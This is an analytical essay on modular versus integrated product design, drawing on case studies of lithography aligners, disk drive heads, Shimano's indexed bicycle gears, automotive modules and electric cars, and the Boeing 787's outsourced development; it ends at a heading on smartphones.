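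GCA had about 90% of the world stepper market when Nikon introduced its first stepper in 1980. Nikon had advantages besides its design. Its machine grew out of a research consortium supported by the Japanese government, and Japanese chip makers soon dominated the memory chip market. Nikon might have gained share from its customers' growth even with a less original design.

Another possibility is that leaders fail because they have less to gain from replacing their own products, as in Igami's account of disk drives. Henderson compared this explanation with the organizational one in a later study of photolithography, described in AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, and found some support for both. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental improvements, and their work on the larger changes was less productive, which is harder to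 explain by incentives alone.

### The modularity trap

Kasper designed the whole machine, so it could have redesigned any link once its engineers saw the need. A firm that buys standard parts may see the need and still be unable to act. Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki called this the "modularity trap" in a 2001 book chapter. Ernst (2004), in *Limits to Modularity*, summarizes their argument that firms working too long within fixed interfaces lose the ability to redesign the system when a new component requires it.

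One example is the magnetoresistive head for disk drives. Older heads read a disk with a coil, in which the passing magnetic marks produce a small voltage. The new head uses a strip whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. It can detect weaker marks, so a disk can hold more data. But the strip cannot write, so the head needs a separate writing element. It also needs different electronics, and contact with a bump on the disk can heat the strip and create a false signal. Engineers therefore had to design the head, the disk, the moving arm and the electronics together.

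IBM, Hitachi and Fujitsu, which made their own heads, found it easier to solve these problems. Western Digital, Maxtor, NEC and Toshiba lacked the necessary skills in-house and fell behind. Firms that made both heads and drives had also adopted an earlier type, the thin-film head, years before independent head suppliers did. NEC and Toshiba were large companies that also made computers, so vertical integration in general was not enough. They needed to understand how the head affected the rest of the drive.

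Ernst gives no market shares for the seven firms. The three that had coped well all later gave up their drive businesses. IBM sold its business to Hitachi, Hitachi's went to Western Digital, and Fujitsu's went to Toshiba. Two of the trapped firms outlasted all three. Western Digital had bought a head maker's assets before it took over Hitachi's business, so it had escaped the trap partly by integrating. The trap can evidently put a firm years behind without putting it out of business.

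Chesbrough concludes that technologies move in cycles, in which the parts are interdependent at first, become modular as engineers learn how they interact, and become interdependent again when the modular design reaches its limits. Ernst extends this to "almost every technology", which is far more than evidence from disk drives can establish. His own research on chip design, based on interviews at 60 companies and 15 research institutions, shows how hard it is to judge such a change while it is happening. Checking that a complex chip would work took 60–70% of hardware design time, and Ernst saw power shifting to firms that combined knowledge of whole systems, chip designs and manufacturing. He was only partly right, because TSMC and specialist designers later succeeded, while Intel, which he had counted among the successful integrated firms, struggled.

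### How a modular phase can end

In *The Integrated and Modular Product Architectures*, Kigawa (2009) reproduces a diagram by Yaichi Aoshima and Akira Takeishi. It shows a modular design improving quickly up to a limit set by its interfaces, while an integrated design improves more slowly but without a limit.

Suppose two products start at zero points. The modular one improves by 20 points a year up to a limit of 100, and the integrated one improves by 10 points a year without limit. Buyers who need 80 points can get them from the modular product after four years but must wait eight for the integrated one. Buyers who need 120 can get them only from the integrated product, after 12 years. If a new component that does not fit the old interfaces lets the integrated product improve by 20 points a year too, it reaches the modular product's limit after five years instead of ten.

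A modular phase can therefore end because buyers need more than the interfaces allow, or because a new component makes redesigning the whole more productive. The magnetoresistive head fits Baldwin and Clark's reasoning better than Christensen's, because the new dependencies it created made integration advantageous again. Only the drive's internal design changed, and PC makers could still plug drives in as before.

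According to Kigawa, ASML gained market share from Nikon and Canon in the late 1990s with a more modular lithography machine. ASML had wanted customers to be able to upgrade it over many years. That plan did not work out, but the modules greatly shortened production times. Kigawa argued that designers would have to return to an integrated architecture as they approached the limits of optics, because interactions around the lens were becoming more serious in a planned generation of machines that used fluorine lasers. The industry abandoned that generation, and ASML went on to dominate the market. Its later machines may have become more integrated inside, but its history of modular design did not prevent it from making them.

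### Recognizing the change in time

Critics can object that researchers label an innovation "architectural" after they know which firms failed. The definition makes this possible because it allows parts to change as long as their basic concepts do not. Canon's gap mechanism was substantially different from Kasper's, so someone could call it a better component rather than an architectural change. Henderson's later study of the same industry even has "radical" innovation in its title.

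In *Architectural Search and Innovation*, Albert and Siggelkow try to make the term "architectural innovation" more precise by dividing it into three types. In a pure architectural innovation, the parts need only minor adjustments. In a composite one, a new arrangement delivers its full benefit only after substantial changes to the parts. They put Canon's aligner in this group. In a component-driven one, a new part makes a new arrangement possible, and the magnetoresistive head seems to belong here. These categories help describe a change, but knowing the outcome could still bias how it is classified. In a proper test, engineers who did not know the outcomes would classify many innovations, including those that established firms survived.

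Bouamama and Shibata (2017), in *Quantifying the emergence of modularity trap Case of Hard Disc Drive industry*, propose a "coupling index" that measures how strongly a product's parts depend on one another. A rising index could warn a firm, before its sales collapse, that its interfaces are breaking down. But engineers can count only the dependencies they know about, and Kasper's engineers did not know about the one that mattered.

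Swapping parts with a competitor's machine, where physically possible, would be a more direct check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kasper's aligner scores 60 for accuracy and Canon's scores 90. Installing Canon's gap mechanism in Kasper's machine raises its score to 65, and installing Kasper's mechanism in Canon's machine lowers its score to 62. Canon's mechanism alone adds 5 points and the rest of Canon's machine alone adds 2, so the other 23 points of the difference come from how they work together. A simpler clue for Kasper was that Canon's aligner looked like a copy but worked much better, so the difference probably lay in something the comparison left out. Customers' reluctance to use the gap on Kasper's own aligners was another clue.

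Watching for a completely new technology would not have helped the leading firms, because they lost their positions to other optical machines. In 1990, X-ray and electron-beam machines were the obvious radical alternatives, but they had not spread to full-scale production. Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) describes the "unexpectedly long old age" of optical lithography.

Takahashi (2015), in *Two different perspectives in innovation research*, suggests that researchers have learned too little about how established firms can adapt, because they increasingly study which firms survive. Kigawa reports one case of adaptation, at the office equipment maker Ricoh. When Ricoh developed software for machines that copied, printed, scanned and faxed, its copier engineers dominated the work and produced a design centred on copying. Ricoh eventually brought together engineers who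 understood each function, gave them substantial resources and let them choose a design without deferring to the copier division.

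## Bicycle gears and cars: modularity that reversed or stalled

In the early 1980s, a bicycle mechanic could combine one company's gear lever with another's chain and a third's derailleur, the mechanism that moves the chain between sprockets. By 1990 this was rarely possible. Fixson and Park (2007), in *The Power of Integrality*, traced how this modular product became integrated within a few years. In the late 1990s, carmakers tried to move from integrated to modular designs, some of them with Christensen's book as required reading, but mostly gave up. Both products were old and well understood, so the theory would predict modular designs.

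### How Shimano tied the gears together

Fixson and Park tracked six bicycle parts: the shifter, derailleur, chain, hub, brake levers and freewheel (the set of sprockets on the rear wheel). More than 50 firms supplied them, and over half of those firms made three parts or fewer. In 1984, only 5.6% of new road bicycle models had all six parts from one supplier. If five firms each make all six parts to a common standard, a bicycle maker can choose among 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. If each firm's parts work only with its own, the bicycle maker has only five choices.

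With older parts, riders had to adjust the lever carefully until the chain sat properly on a sprocket. In 1985 the Japanese company Shimano introduced indexed shifting, in which each click of the lever lines up the derailleur with one sprocket.

If each click moves the derailleur by 5 mm but the sprockets on another firm's freewheel are 5.5 mm apart, the error is 0.5 mm after one click and 2.5 mm after five, which leaves the chain almost halfway between two sprockets. A rider could correct this by feel with an old-fashioned lever, but not with one that has fixed positions. Shimano therefore redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain together. Mechanics could remove the parts as easily as before, but could no longer replace them with another firm's. In 1989 Shimano added a freewheel that let riders change gear while pedalling hard. It fitted the hub in only one position, so the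 hub became part of the set too.

SunTour, Shimano's closest rival, released its own indexed system in 1986, and the Italian firm Campagnolo followed in 1987. Each system was incompatible with the others. If a firm made only one or two parts, those parts no longer worked with most of the products they used to work with.

| Year | Road models with all six parts from one firm | Mountain models with all six parts from one firm | Concentration, road | Concentration, mountain |
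|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 13.4% | 7.0% | 1,150–2,700 | 1,310–4,350 |
| 1988 | 38.8% | 46.8% | 2,400–4,420 | 3,060–7,620 |
| 1990 | Over 90% | Over 90% | 4,150–4,220 | 6,380–6,790 |

Each concentration figure is a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The ranges cover the six parts. In 1990 Shimano had 57% of the road market, Campagnolo 28% and SunTour 11%, which gives 57² + 28² + 11² = 4,154. In mountain bicycles, Shimano had almost 80%.

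These are shares of the models listed in a magazine's database, not of bicycles sold, and the database left out bicycles that cost less than $150. The change is too large to be explained by how it was measured, but mixed parts could have stayed in use longer on the cheapest bicycles.

Shimano already made all six parts before 1985. Fixson and Park argue that this breadth helped it conceive the new design, so the firm's boundaries preceded the product's architecture. But breadth alone was not enough, since SunTour also made all six parts and by 1988 had 14% of the mountain-bike market to Shimano's 77%. Because the improvement came from how the parts worked together, competitors found it hard to tell what made Shimano's system better, and they took several years to catch up.

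### Why buyers accepted the loss of choice

Most riders buy a complete bicycle and never choose a derailleur, so they gave up little that they had been using and got gears that anyone could operate. The timing also helped, because mountain bicycles were becoming popular and a rider on rough ground needs to keep both hands on the handlebars and watch the path. Mountain bicycles made up 6.7% of the American market in 1983 and about 45% of the listed models by 1990.

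Dealers had more to lose, because repairing the new parts required special tools. Shimano gave them the tools and sent technicians to train them. It had learned from a failure in the early 1980s, when it launched incompatible parts designed to reduce air resistance and expected dealers to pay for the tools. Most customers saw no value in those parts, and Shimano went back to interchangeable ones.

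Fixson and Park also considered whether marketing or prices could explain Shimano's success. The three leading firms bought similar amounts of advertising in *Bicycling* magazine, and all three sold parts across the price range. But these checks would not detect discounts to bicycle makers. In 1990 SRAM, a young American competitor, sued Shimano over its discounts to makers that bought complete sets, and the companies settled. Such discounts could have sped up the concentration, though they can't explain why rivals copied the indexed design.

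Shimano kept growing. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Shimano And The High-End Road Bike Industry*, it was a $1.6 billion company by 2006, with a net income of $186 million.

### Was shifting not yet good enough?

This history can fit Christensen's theory, in which integrated designs return when a product falls short of what customers need. On this reading, bicycles were good enough in most respects but did not change gear well enough. The figures for mountain bicycles are consistent with this. Riders put them to a new and more demanding use, and they moved from the less integrated group in 1985 to the more integrated one in 1988.

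The order of events fits less well. Shimano introduced indexed shifting on its best road parts, for riders whose needs had not obviously changed, and only later brought it to mountain bikes. By 1987 it had extended the system to a low-priced road line. Fixson and Park describe this as a deliberate move by one firm, not a response to new demands. Riders may not have known they wanted easier shifting until someone offered it.

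The explanation is also too flexible. Before Shimano launched its aerodynamic parts, an analyst could have said that air resistance was not yet good enough, especially for racers, and predicted that an integrated set would win. Shimano tried the same strategy twice in a few years, with opposite results. To tell the two cases apart in advance, the analyst would have needed separate evidence of what riders valued, such as how much more they would pay after trying a prototype. Ernst reports Chesbrough's complaint that theories of modularity "predict too much", but this theory has the opposite problem if an analyst can pick the inadequate feature after the result is known.

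The theory also predicts that modular parts should return once shifting becomes more than good enough. Four decades later, shifters and rear derailleurs from different makers still generally do not work together, although some chains and sprockets do. Extra gears and electronic shifting may have kept raising the standard for racers, which would explain the delay, but this explanation is less plausible for people who ride to the shops.

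Baldwin and Clark's theory doesn't cover this case either, because none of its six operations merges modules back together. Fixson and Park propose adding "re-integrating" as a seventh. Re-integrating makes sense whenever the gain from designing parts jointly exceeds the value of being able to replace them separately, whether or not customers' needs have changed.

### The forecast about cars

American carmakers went through an earlier period of specialization. In *Innovation, Modularity, and Vertical Deintegration*, Argyres and Bigelow (2010) studied the 1920s and early 1930s, when the industry was settling on a standard car design. They expected carmakers to make fewer parts themselves as components became more standardized, with firms at the expensive end of the market staying more integrated. This resembles Christensen's sequence, but the cause is agreement on a design rather than surplus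 performance. Specialization did not continue steadily after that. In *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and ‘Modularity’-as-Frame*, MacDuffie (2013) dates the American industry's peak of vertical integration to the mid-1950s.

In the 2004 talk transcribed by Asymco, Christensen said that cars had become more than good enough for all but the most demanding customers. His family had just sold a Toyota Corolla after 180,000 trouble-free miles, and he had no use for a more reliable car. He thought carmakers now competed on speed and customization, and that this had made cars modular. Dana, which once supplied axles, now supplied a complete rolling chassis, so Dana rather than Ford determined how smooth the ride felt.

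Christensen concluded that profit would move from carmakers to the suppliers of these large modules, following his rule about the conservation of attractive profits. General Motors had spun off its parts operations as Delphi in 1999, and Ford had spun off Visteon in 2000. Christensen compared the two carmakers to IBM, which had put Intel and Microsoft into business. He said the carmakers had sold the subsystems "where in the future the money would be made".

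Delphi filed for bankruptcy in 2005, Dana in 2006 and Visteon in 2009. Ford had to take back 23 of Visteon's plants and offices in 2005. The bankruptcies alone do not refute the forecast, because Delphi and Visteon had inherited high labour costs from their parent companies, and General Motors and Chrysler also went bankrupt in 2009.

How the industry divided its value is better evidence. According to *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015), carmakers held a fairly stable share of that value, between 70% and just over 80%, from 1984 to 2004, even as they bought more parts from outside. So the shift that Christensen described as under way had not shown up by the time he spoke. Afterwards, the share of seats that carmakers bought as complete modules from one supplier fell from 70% in 2005 to 30% in 2015, because they preferred to buy the components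 in bulk and hire another firm to assemble them. Johnson Controls, one of the module suppliers Christensen had named, wanted to sell its seat business.

### What carmakers called a module

In the car industry, a "module" was a group of neighbouring parts that workers could put together separately and install in one step. Carmakers first moved awkward jobs, such as assembling the dashboard, off the main production line, then gave the work to suppliers who paid lower wages. These boundaries suited production but did not separate the car's functions. A dashboard contains pieces of the steering, heating, entertainment and safety systems, and each piece depends on others elsewhere in the car. By Ulrich's definition, the dashboard is closer to an integrated design.

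Christensen seems to have mistaken a change in who made the parts for a change in how they fitted together. Even his example of speed, a Toyota built to order in five days, counts against his view. MacDuffie reports that Toyota showed little interest in modules because it already worked closely with its suppliers on design and feared that modules would harm quality.

A Ford task force divided the whole car into 19 modules, and executives hoped that suppliers would design them independently, as in the computer industry. The chief engineer of one new model intended to use all 19 but used none.

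One of the rejected designs was an instrument panel from Visteon, which said the panel weighed 44% less than a traditional one, had 30% fewer components and cost 20% less. Its top half opened on a hinge so that owners could add new electronics. Ford's engineers liked the idea, but its flat wiring did not meet their requirements for heat and vibration, and the windscreen was in the way of the hinge. Closer cooperation might have revealed these problems earlier. Visteon's engineers had wanted less supervision, while some at Ford duplicated Visteon's work because they did not trust it.

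Noise and vibration are especially hard to assign to one module. Engineers can model them but cannot fully assess them until the whole car exists. Crash safety is similarly hard to assign because it depends on how the body, seats, belts and airbags behave together. Surplus reliability did not remove these dependencies. Christensen's own conditions for a workable interface included predictability, so he had a reason to doubt that the car was ready to be divided this way.

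Hyundai had more success with modularity by applying it more narrowly. It limited itself to three modules (chassis, dashboard and front end) and bought them from Mobis, an affiliate it had formed from its own parts businesses. Between 30% and 40% of Mobis's design engineers came from Hyundai, and the two companies' engineers met frequently when a noise problem crossed a module boundary. By 2010 Mobis was more profitable than Hyundai Motor. This is only weak support for Christensen, because Mobis also had a lucrative replacement parts business and a nearly guaranteed customer. Its modules became more integrated internally as they improved, and the two companies came to work together more closely.

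### Why carmakers stayed in charge

Interdependence explains why the modules disappointed engineers, but not why carmakers kept most of the value while continuing to outsource. Jacobides and colleagues attribute this to carmakers' legal responsibility for the vehicle. Carmakers have to certify that it meets safety and emissions rules, they organize recalls, and they bear most of the liability for defects. They therefore need to understand even the parts they do not make, and suppliers were reluctant to take over certification.

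Carmakers also owned the brands and controlled sales through their dealers. They wrote their own specifications for parts and refused suppliers' proposals for components that would fit any make of car. A supplier therefore had to invest in equipment for one customer, which could threaten to give the next contract to someone else. A PC assembler had no comparable power over Intel. Because a car model lasted four to six years, carmakers also had time to notice their mistake and reverse it.

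Liability probably mattered less than control over specifications. Liability gives carmakers a reason to supervise suppliers, but it does not stop a supplier of something essential and unique from charging a high price. The car industry thus split into more specialized firms without adopting modular designs.

The theories influenced this episode. When Whitney visited one of the three big American carmakers in 2000, he saw *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *Design Rules* on many engineers' shelves and learned that management had made them required reading. Baldwin told Jacobides and colleagues that she and Clark had worried more about suppliers gaining power than about "the possibility that the framework just didn't fit". If the industry had become modular, its managers' belief in the theory would have been part of the reason. It did not become modular, even though powerful firms were trying to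 make it so.

### Electric cars

In 2015, Jacobides and colleagues expected carmakers to remain in charge of the whole vehicle even if electric motors replaced engines. Since then, two of the most successful makers of electric cars have brought more of the important parts in-house. Tesla designs its own battery packs, motors, self-driving computer and much of its software. During the 2021 chip shortage, it rewrote software so that its cars could use chips that were still available. BYD, a Chinese company that began as a battery maker, produces its own batteries and many of its own power chips.

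Some car designs have become more integrated too. In BYD's Seal, launched in 2022, the top of the battery pack is also the floor of the passenger compartment, much as the body of Ulrich's trailer was also its suspension. This saves space and stiffens the car, but makes the battery harder to change independently. Christensen could explain this as a return to integration because early electric cars had too little range, which depends on the battery, motor, cooling and weight together.

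The battery industry complicates this explanation. CATL, a Chinese specialist that supplies many competing carmakers, made a profit of about 51 billion yuan in 2024, while BYD made about 40 billion on more than twice the revenue. Carmakers can evidently buy battery packs from an outside firm, and a supplier can finally earn the kind of profit Christensen expected for Delphi and Visteon. CATL makes the part that most limits an electric car's range and price, and few rivals can match it at the same scale.

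BYD's cheaper cars are harder to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that vertical integration is a handicap in serving easily satisfied customers. BYD has used integration to cut costs, and in 2023 it launched the Seagull, a small electric car, in China for less than $11,000.

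## The Boeing 787: development divided among suppliers

Carmakers asked suppliers for modules of a product they already understood well. Boeing took a bigger risk with the 787 Dreamliner, a long-range jet whose body and wings are mostly carbon-fibre composite instead of aluminium. It asked other companies to design and build whole sections of the aircraft, even though using this much composite was untried. The first delivery came more than three years late.

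The 787 is a useful test of Christensen's theory because airlines wanted better performance than their existing aircraft offered. Boeing promised an aircraft that would burn 20% less fuel than others of its size, and had 895 orders by November 2008. Under Christensen's theory, an integrated design should have had the advantage.

### How Boeing divided the work

*Application* (Sodhi and Tang, 2012) updates a case study of the 787 programme that Christopher Tang and Joshua Zimmerman published in 2009. Boeing wanted to cut development time from the usual six years to four, and cost from $10 billion to $6 billion. The case study compares this plan with Boeing's arrangements for the 737, a smaller jet that dates from the 1960s.

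| | 737 | 787 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work outsourced | 35–50% | 70% |
| Direct suppliers | Thousands | About 50 main partners |
| Partners' task | Parts | Complete sections |
| Contracts | Fixed price, with penalties for delay | Shared risk |
| Final assembly by Boeing | 30 days | 3 days |

The outsourcing shares make the change look bigger than it was. A Boeing manager quoted in Destefani's *A Look at Boeing's Outsourcing Strategy* said that 65–70% of a typical aircraft's content already came from outside. Boeing made a similar point to Reuters, and Peterson's (2011) special report for the agency, *A wing and a prayer*, puts the bought-in share of the 787's airframe at 65%, comparable to the 777's. The bigger change was that partners designed their own sections of the 787, and Boeing outsourced the design of the wings for the first time. Boeing had traditionally given suppliers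 finished designs to follow, a system it called "build-to-print", according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *It's Time to Rethink Boeing's Global Manufacturing Approach*.

The nose came from Wichita, Kansas, and other body sections came from Japan and Italy. A plant in Charleston, South Carolina, joined several sections. Modified 747s then flew them to Everett, near Seattle, for final assembly.

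Partners paid for their own development work and would recover nothing until Boeing delivered the first aircraft, to All Nippon Airways. In return, they kept their intellectual property and got a larger share of the work. According to Lab Manager's *A Product Co-Development Cautionary Tale*, having Japanese partners also made Japanese airlines more willing to buy the 787. The aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia told Peterson that many of Boeing's leaders did not want to make a big investment, and that sharing the cost was the only way to get the programme started.

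### A warning from inside Boeing

In February 2001, L. J. Hart-Smith, a senior Boeing engineer, warned a company symposium about this kind of plan. *Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001) argued that an outside supplier needs a more complete specification than an in-house team, which can correct omissions without renegotiating a contract. A company that stops making something may also lose the people who know how to specify it.

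Hart-Smith's most specific warning concerned the joins between barrel-shaped sections of the fuselage. Workers can adjust the end of a barrel slightly to match its neighbour only if some joints and stiffeners near the end are still unfastened. A supplier that completely finishes a barrel before delivery removes this freedom and can create more work at final assembly. When Boeing's Wichita plant began to complete whole 737 fuselages, engineers replaced the joins between barrels with upper and lower panels that workers could adjust. Hart-Smith concluded that a company that changes who does the work must often redesign the joins as well.

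He also predicted that outsourcing the work would shift the profit to suppliers. A 5% profit on a quarter of an aircraft's value is worth 1.25% of the total, while a 15% profit on a fiftieth is worth 0.3%. The company in charge of the whole aircraft also has to rescue any supplier in trouble, because one missing section stops the line. His main example was the DC-10, a 1970s airliner. He said its suppliers made all the profits while Douglas absorbed the cost overruns, but he gave no financial accounts to support this. Douglas also shared its market with Lockheed's very similar TriStar, which could by itself explain poor profits.

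Hart-Smith thought outsourcing made sense for engines and for precision parts from specialists whose expensive machines serve many customers. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003), the engineers and managers who first heard his paper received it well.

### Three years late

Boeing showed the first 787 to the public in July 2007. It was largely a shell, with temporary fasteners in many places. Boeing had planned the first flight for late August, but the company was short of permanent bolts and the flight control software was not ready.

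Sections had also arrived without much of the wiring and equipment that partners were supposed to install. Mike Bair, the programme's first head, later said that Boeing had designed its assembly system for 1,200 parts and "threw 30,000 at it" (*Speaking out on aerospace manufacturing*, The Fabricator). He said that some partners had passed the engineering on to subcontractors.

The 787 first flew on 15 December 2009, almost 28 months late. Boeing had promised the first delivery for May 2008 and made it in September 2011, 40 months late. A 58-day strike in 2008 can explain only a small part of these delays.

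By early 2011, the programme was already at least several billion dollars over budget by some estimates. By 2016, Boeing had spent over $28 billion more on the aircraft built so far than they would have cost at the average it expected over the whole programme. Some of this excess was the normal cost of learning to make a new aircraft, but the total far exceeded the $4 billion that Boeing had hoped to save on development.

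### Where the interfaces failed

The 787's problems involved all three of Christensen's conditions for a workable interface: that companies can specify it, verify it and predict its effects.

The fuselage joins were hard to verify before final assembly. Suppose each barrel passes inspection if its radius is within 2 mm of the drawing. If one barrel is 2 mm too large and its neighbour 2 mm too small, both pass, but their edges are 4 mm apart. In 2007, Boeing's workers found a gap of about 8 mm where the first nose met the section behind it.

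The new material made such gaps harder to close. AIN (2006), an aviation news service, described how partners laid carbon fibre on a huge mould and baked it in a pressurized oven for eight to ten hours. A barrel made in one piece has no lengthwise joints to leave open, so the adjustment Hart-Smith described was mostly impossible.

Boeing expected a shared digital model to ensure that parts would fit together. CIO Insight's *Boeing* describes how companies in different countries designed their own pieces while the system combined and checked their data in real time. But a digital model can show only that the designs fit, not that factories have followed them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Inside Boeing's 787 Factory* reports two faults in parts from the Italian partner Alenia. In 2009, Boeing found wrinkles in the skin of fuselage sections, caused by stiffeners that did not meet the specification.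 In 2010, it found that Alenia had wrongly tightened shims, thin pieces that fill gaps, in the horizontal tail. Both were failures to meet a known specification, so they are better evidence of poor quality control than of an interface that nobody understood.

The join between the wing and the body is better evidence for Christensen's theory. Two Japanese companies built the parts that meet there. Mitsubishi built the wings, and Fuji built the central box they attach to. In a ground test in 2009, the join proved weaker than Boeing had predicted with a computer model, and Boeing had to reinforce it before the first flight. The companies had specified the join and could test it, but they did not predict how it would behave under load.

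Weight is easy to specify and measure for each section, but extra weight in one section affects the whole aircraft. Added material in the wing join, for example, shortens the aircraft's range and may require more strength elsewhere. If one partner saves weight, another can use the allowance only if someone responsible for the whole aircraft reassigns it. In 2009, the first 787s were at least 2.2 tonnes over their design weight, and analysts expected a 15% loss of range.

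The 787's electrical system was unusually important because it does jobs that compressed air from the engines does on most airliners. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two aircraft, and regulators grounded the fleet for about three months. Boeing had expected a battery to emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but both failures came within the fleet's first 100,000 hours. On one aircraft, a short circuit in a single cell had spread to the others, which Boeing had not anticipated in its safety assessment. The repair included a steel box around the battery and a vent to the outside. These changes made the effect of a battery failure on the rest of the aircraft predictable, although Boeing did not know exactly what had caused the short circuit.

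Even the 787's engines, its most clearly modular feature, were less modular than Boeing had hoped. Airlines were supposed to be able to replace a General Electric engine with a Rolls-Royce one, or the reverse, within 24 hours, but Sodhi and Tang report that the change took 15 days because some parts were incompatible.

### Was the 787 modular too early?

In *The 787's Problems Run Deeper Than Outsourcing* (2013), James Allworth, who had written a book with Christensen the year before, blamed Boeing for dividing up the design too soon. In a passage quoted in Wei's *Vertical integration versus modularity*, Allworth argued that a company making a truly new product should keep as much of the design as possible under its own control. Like Christensen, he reasoned that engineers then keep more freedom and do not have to foresee every dependency.

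New materials might have delayed the 787 anyway. Airbus's A350 also has a composite body and wings, with 52% of the airframe bought in and a fuselage made from panels instead of one-piece barrels. It reached its first customer at the end of 2014, at least a year late. This suggests that composites explain some of the 787's delay but not most of it, although Airbus had been able to learn from Boeing's mistakes. Keeping more work inside one company does not always prevent delays either. Airbus's mostly metal A380 was about two years late, largely because Airbus's own sites had used incompatible versions of their design software and the wiring did not fit. Boeing avoided that problem by giving all its partners the same software.

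Poor oversight explains another part of the delay. Vought, which made part of the rear fuselage, did not tell Boeing that it had hired another company to coordinate its suppliers. Boeing used an online system to learn of late parts, but some suppliers did not enter accurate or timely information. Sodhi and Tang think the underlying mistake was to appoint leaders with too little experience of managing suppliers. Vought and Alenia needed much more help than other partners, which supports this view, because dividing the design should not have caused such a difference by itself. The bolt shortage was also a failure of planning, since Boeing knew how the bolts fitted.

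The contracts may have made delays worse. Suppose one partner could finish in month 24 by paying for overtime, but expects another section to be late and the first delivery to slip by six months. It will be paid at the same time either way, so it skips the overtime. Sodhi and Tang argue that the contracts gave partners an incentive to work slowly, but they do not identify one that did. Partners with their own money tied up in development also had a reason to want early delivery.

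With so many partners, even a small risk of delay at each one makes a delay somewhere likely. If each of 50 partners independently has a 95% chance of delivering on time, the chance that all of them do is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A company that makes every section itself faces the same risk, but it can move people to whichever section is late, which Boeing at first had little power to do.

The contracts also failed to shift the risk as intended. Boeing had to compensate airlines for late aircraft, and in 2008 it paid Spirit AeroSystems, which made the nose, about $125 million to keep its work going. Boeing ended up paying for its suppliers' troubles, as Hart-Smith had predicted, but several suppliers also lost heavily, though he had expected them to prosper.

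These causes are hard to separate because Boeing changed so much at once. Its chief executive, Jim McNerney, admitted in 2010 that the plan had included "too many firsts". Aboulafia told MIT Technology Review that outsourcing might have worked with a traditional design but was bound to fail with composites and new techniques. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared outsourcing at Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing and found results ranging from great success to severe delay, so outsourcing alone does not explain the 787's problems.

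The charge of premature modularity is therefore convincing for the wing join and the battery, where important dependencies were unknown, but weak for the bolts and Alenia's defects. It would be more accurate to say that Boeing divided the design work among companies as if the sections were independent, because the 787's structure was never very modular. Hart-Smith's paper supports this criticism better than Allworth's article does, because he described the problem with the joins before Boeing had designed the aircraft.

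### How Boeing regained control

Boeing replaced Bair in 2007 with Patrick Shanahan, who knew more about supply chains, and sent its own staff to suppliers' factories. It also opened a Production Integration Center in Everett, where staff worked around the clock, six days a week, to track the progress of seven main partners. One of its managers said in HeraldNet's *Boeing's integration center helps keep the Dreamliner on track* that opening the center earlier would not have prevented the delay.

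Boeing also bought the Charleston plant that joined the fuselage sections, acquiring Vought's half in 2008 and Alenia's at the end of 2009. In 2009, it paid $580 million for Vought's own operations in South Carolina.

Kotha and Srikanth (2013), in *Managing a Global Partnership Model*, group these measures into four: placing some teams together, setting up the integration centre, taking back some of the suppliers' work, and using Boeing's bargaining power to make partners change. Boeing needed to see what its partners were doing, find out who knew what, and give them reasons to share that information. This supports the view that a standard interface and a contract were not enough. Boeing did not return to making everything itself, but it promised to do more of the design of the next version, the 787-9, in-house.

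### Knowing more than a company makes

A company can buy a part and still employ people who understand how it works. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied this arrangement in aircraft engine control systems. Engine makers buy many of the components from specialists but keep detailed knowledge of the technologies inside them. Prencipe (2000) found that they need this knowledge to specify, assess and test components and fit them into the engine. It also lets them take advantage of rapid changes in fields such as digital electronics.

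Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, distinguish four situations. A "systems integrator" here is a company that buys most of its parts but keeps enough knowledge to coordinate the suppliers and redesign the whole product.

| | Effects between parts are predictable | Effects between parts are unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts' technology changes slowly** | Buy at arm's length (PCs) | Use a systems integrator (cars) |
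| **Parts' technology changes quickly** | Use a systems integrator (medicines) | Keep the work in one company or a very close network (mobile phone systems) |

The PC is an odd example of slow change, since its processors improved faster than almost any other product. Most PC makers bought processors without knowing how to design them, so predictable interfaces seem to matter more than the speed of change.

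Brusoni and Pavitt's *Problem solving and the co-ordination of innovative activities* (2003) describes chemical companies that lost this knowledge after outsourcing their engineering. They became "poor clients", unable to specify what they needed or to step in when something went wrong. Projects performed best when engineers from both sides worked as one team, less well when the chemical companies ran them alone, and worst when contractors had full responsibility from the start.

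These studies suggest that a company can outsource components without relying entirely on the interfaces between them, if it keeps its own knowledge of those components. Keeping that knowledge costs money, because the company pays for expertise that its suppliers also have. Boeing was able to repair sections built by other companies, which suggests that it still had much of the necessary knowledge, but it had not arranged to use that knowledge early enough.

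### The later record

The 787 eventually sold well, and Boeing had delivered more than 1,100 by the end of 2024. But in 2020, Boeing again found problems with the fuselage joins. Some gaps between sections exceeded the permitted 0.005 inches, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, and Boeing delivered very few 787s until August 2022. The University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* recommends closer integration for critical components. Yet some of the faulty joins came from the South Carolina factory that Boeing had owned since 2009, so ownership alone had not prevented the defects.

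Boeing sold its Wichita plant in 2005, early in the 787's development, and the plant became Spirit AeroSystems. Spirit made the 787's nose and most of the 737's fuselage. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's workers had removed the panel so that Spirit's workers could repair faulty rivets, and had put it back without the bolts that held it in place. That July, Boeing agreed to buy Spirit for $4.7 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in December 2025, and Airbus took over the Spirit plants that supplied Airbus aircraft.

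Boeing bought Spirit partly for safety, but also because Spirit had been losing money and relying on advances from Boeing, which could not build 737s without it. Hart-Smith had written in 2001 that a sole supplier with problems it could not solve could expect its customer to buy it.

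## Smartphones: integration that lasted

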